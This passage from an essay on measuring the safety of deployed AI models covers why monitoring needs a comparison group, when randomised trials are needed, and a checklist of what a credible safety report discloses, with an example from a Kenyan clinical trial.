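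Monitoring alone doesn't measure what the error rate would have been without the assistant, though. The invented office could learn from it that its error rate had risen from 6% to 7%, but not whether the assistant caused the increase.

The right standard depends mainly on whether people can trace an individual harm to the model. They could trace the false tip, so better log review would have done far more good than a trial. They usually can't trace an extra wrong payment or an extra death among sick patients, so claims about those harms need a comparison group. For rare deaths, only a very large randomised comparison would be convincing. Until someone runs one, a developer should publish the highest rate of harm consistent with the data instead of calling the tool safe.

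An organisation can combine a trial with monitoring by always handling a random share of cases without the model, which gives each new version a current comparison. For average errors, this is better evidence than an old trial or a dashboard without a control group. However, the organisation loses some of the time the model would have saved, and a small comparison group will not reveal rare harm.

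### What a credible report discloses

Readers can judge a safety claim only if the organisation publishes enough about how it reached it. A credible report should include:

- The definition of an error and of severe harm, any changes since before launch, and results under both definitions if they changed.
- The comparison, including who worked without the model, during which period, and how the organisation decided who got access.
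- The review process, including who the reviewers were, whether they knew which cases involved the model, and what share of known errors they caught.
- The share of cases covered, with the number that nobody checked or that dropped out. The Kenyan researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the assisted group and 29 in the other, which could matter when each group had only about 100 treatment failures.
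- The exact model version, with the dates of any updates. The Kenyan paper names a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began on 22 April, so either the model changed early in the trial or one of the details is wrong.
- The analysis plan and the date the analysts fixed it, including the non-inferiority margin.
- Who paid for the study, who supplied the model, and whether either of them chose the reviewers or could block publication.
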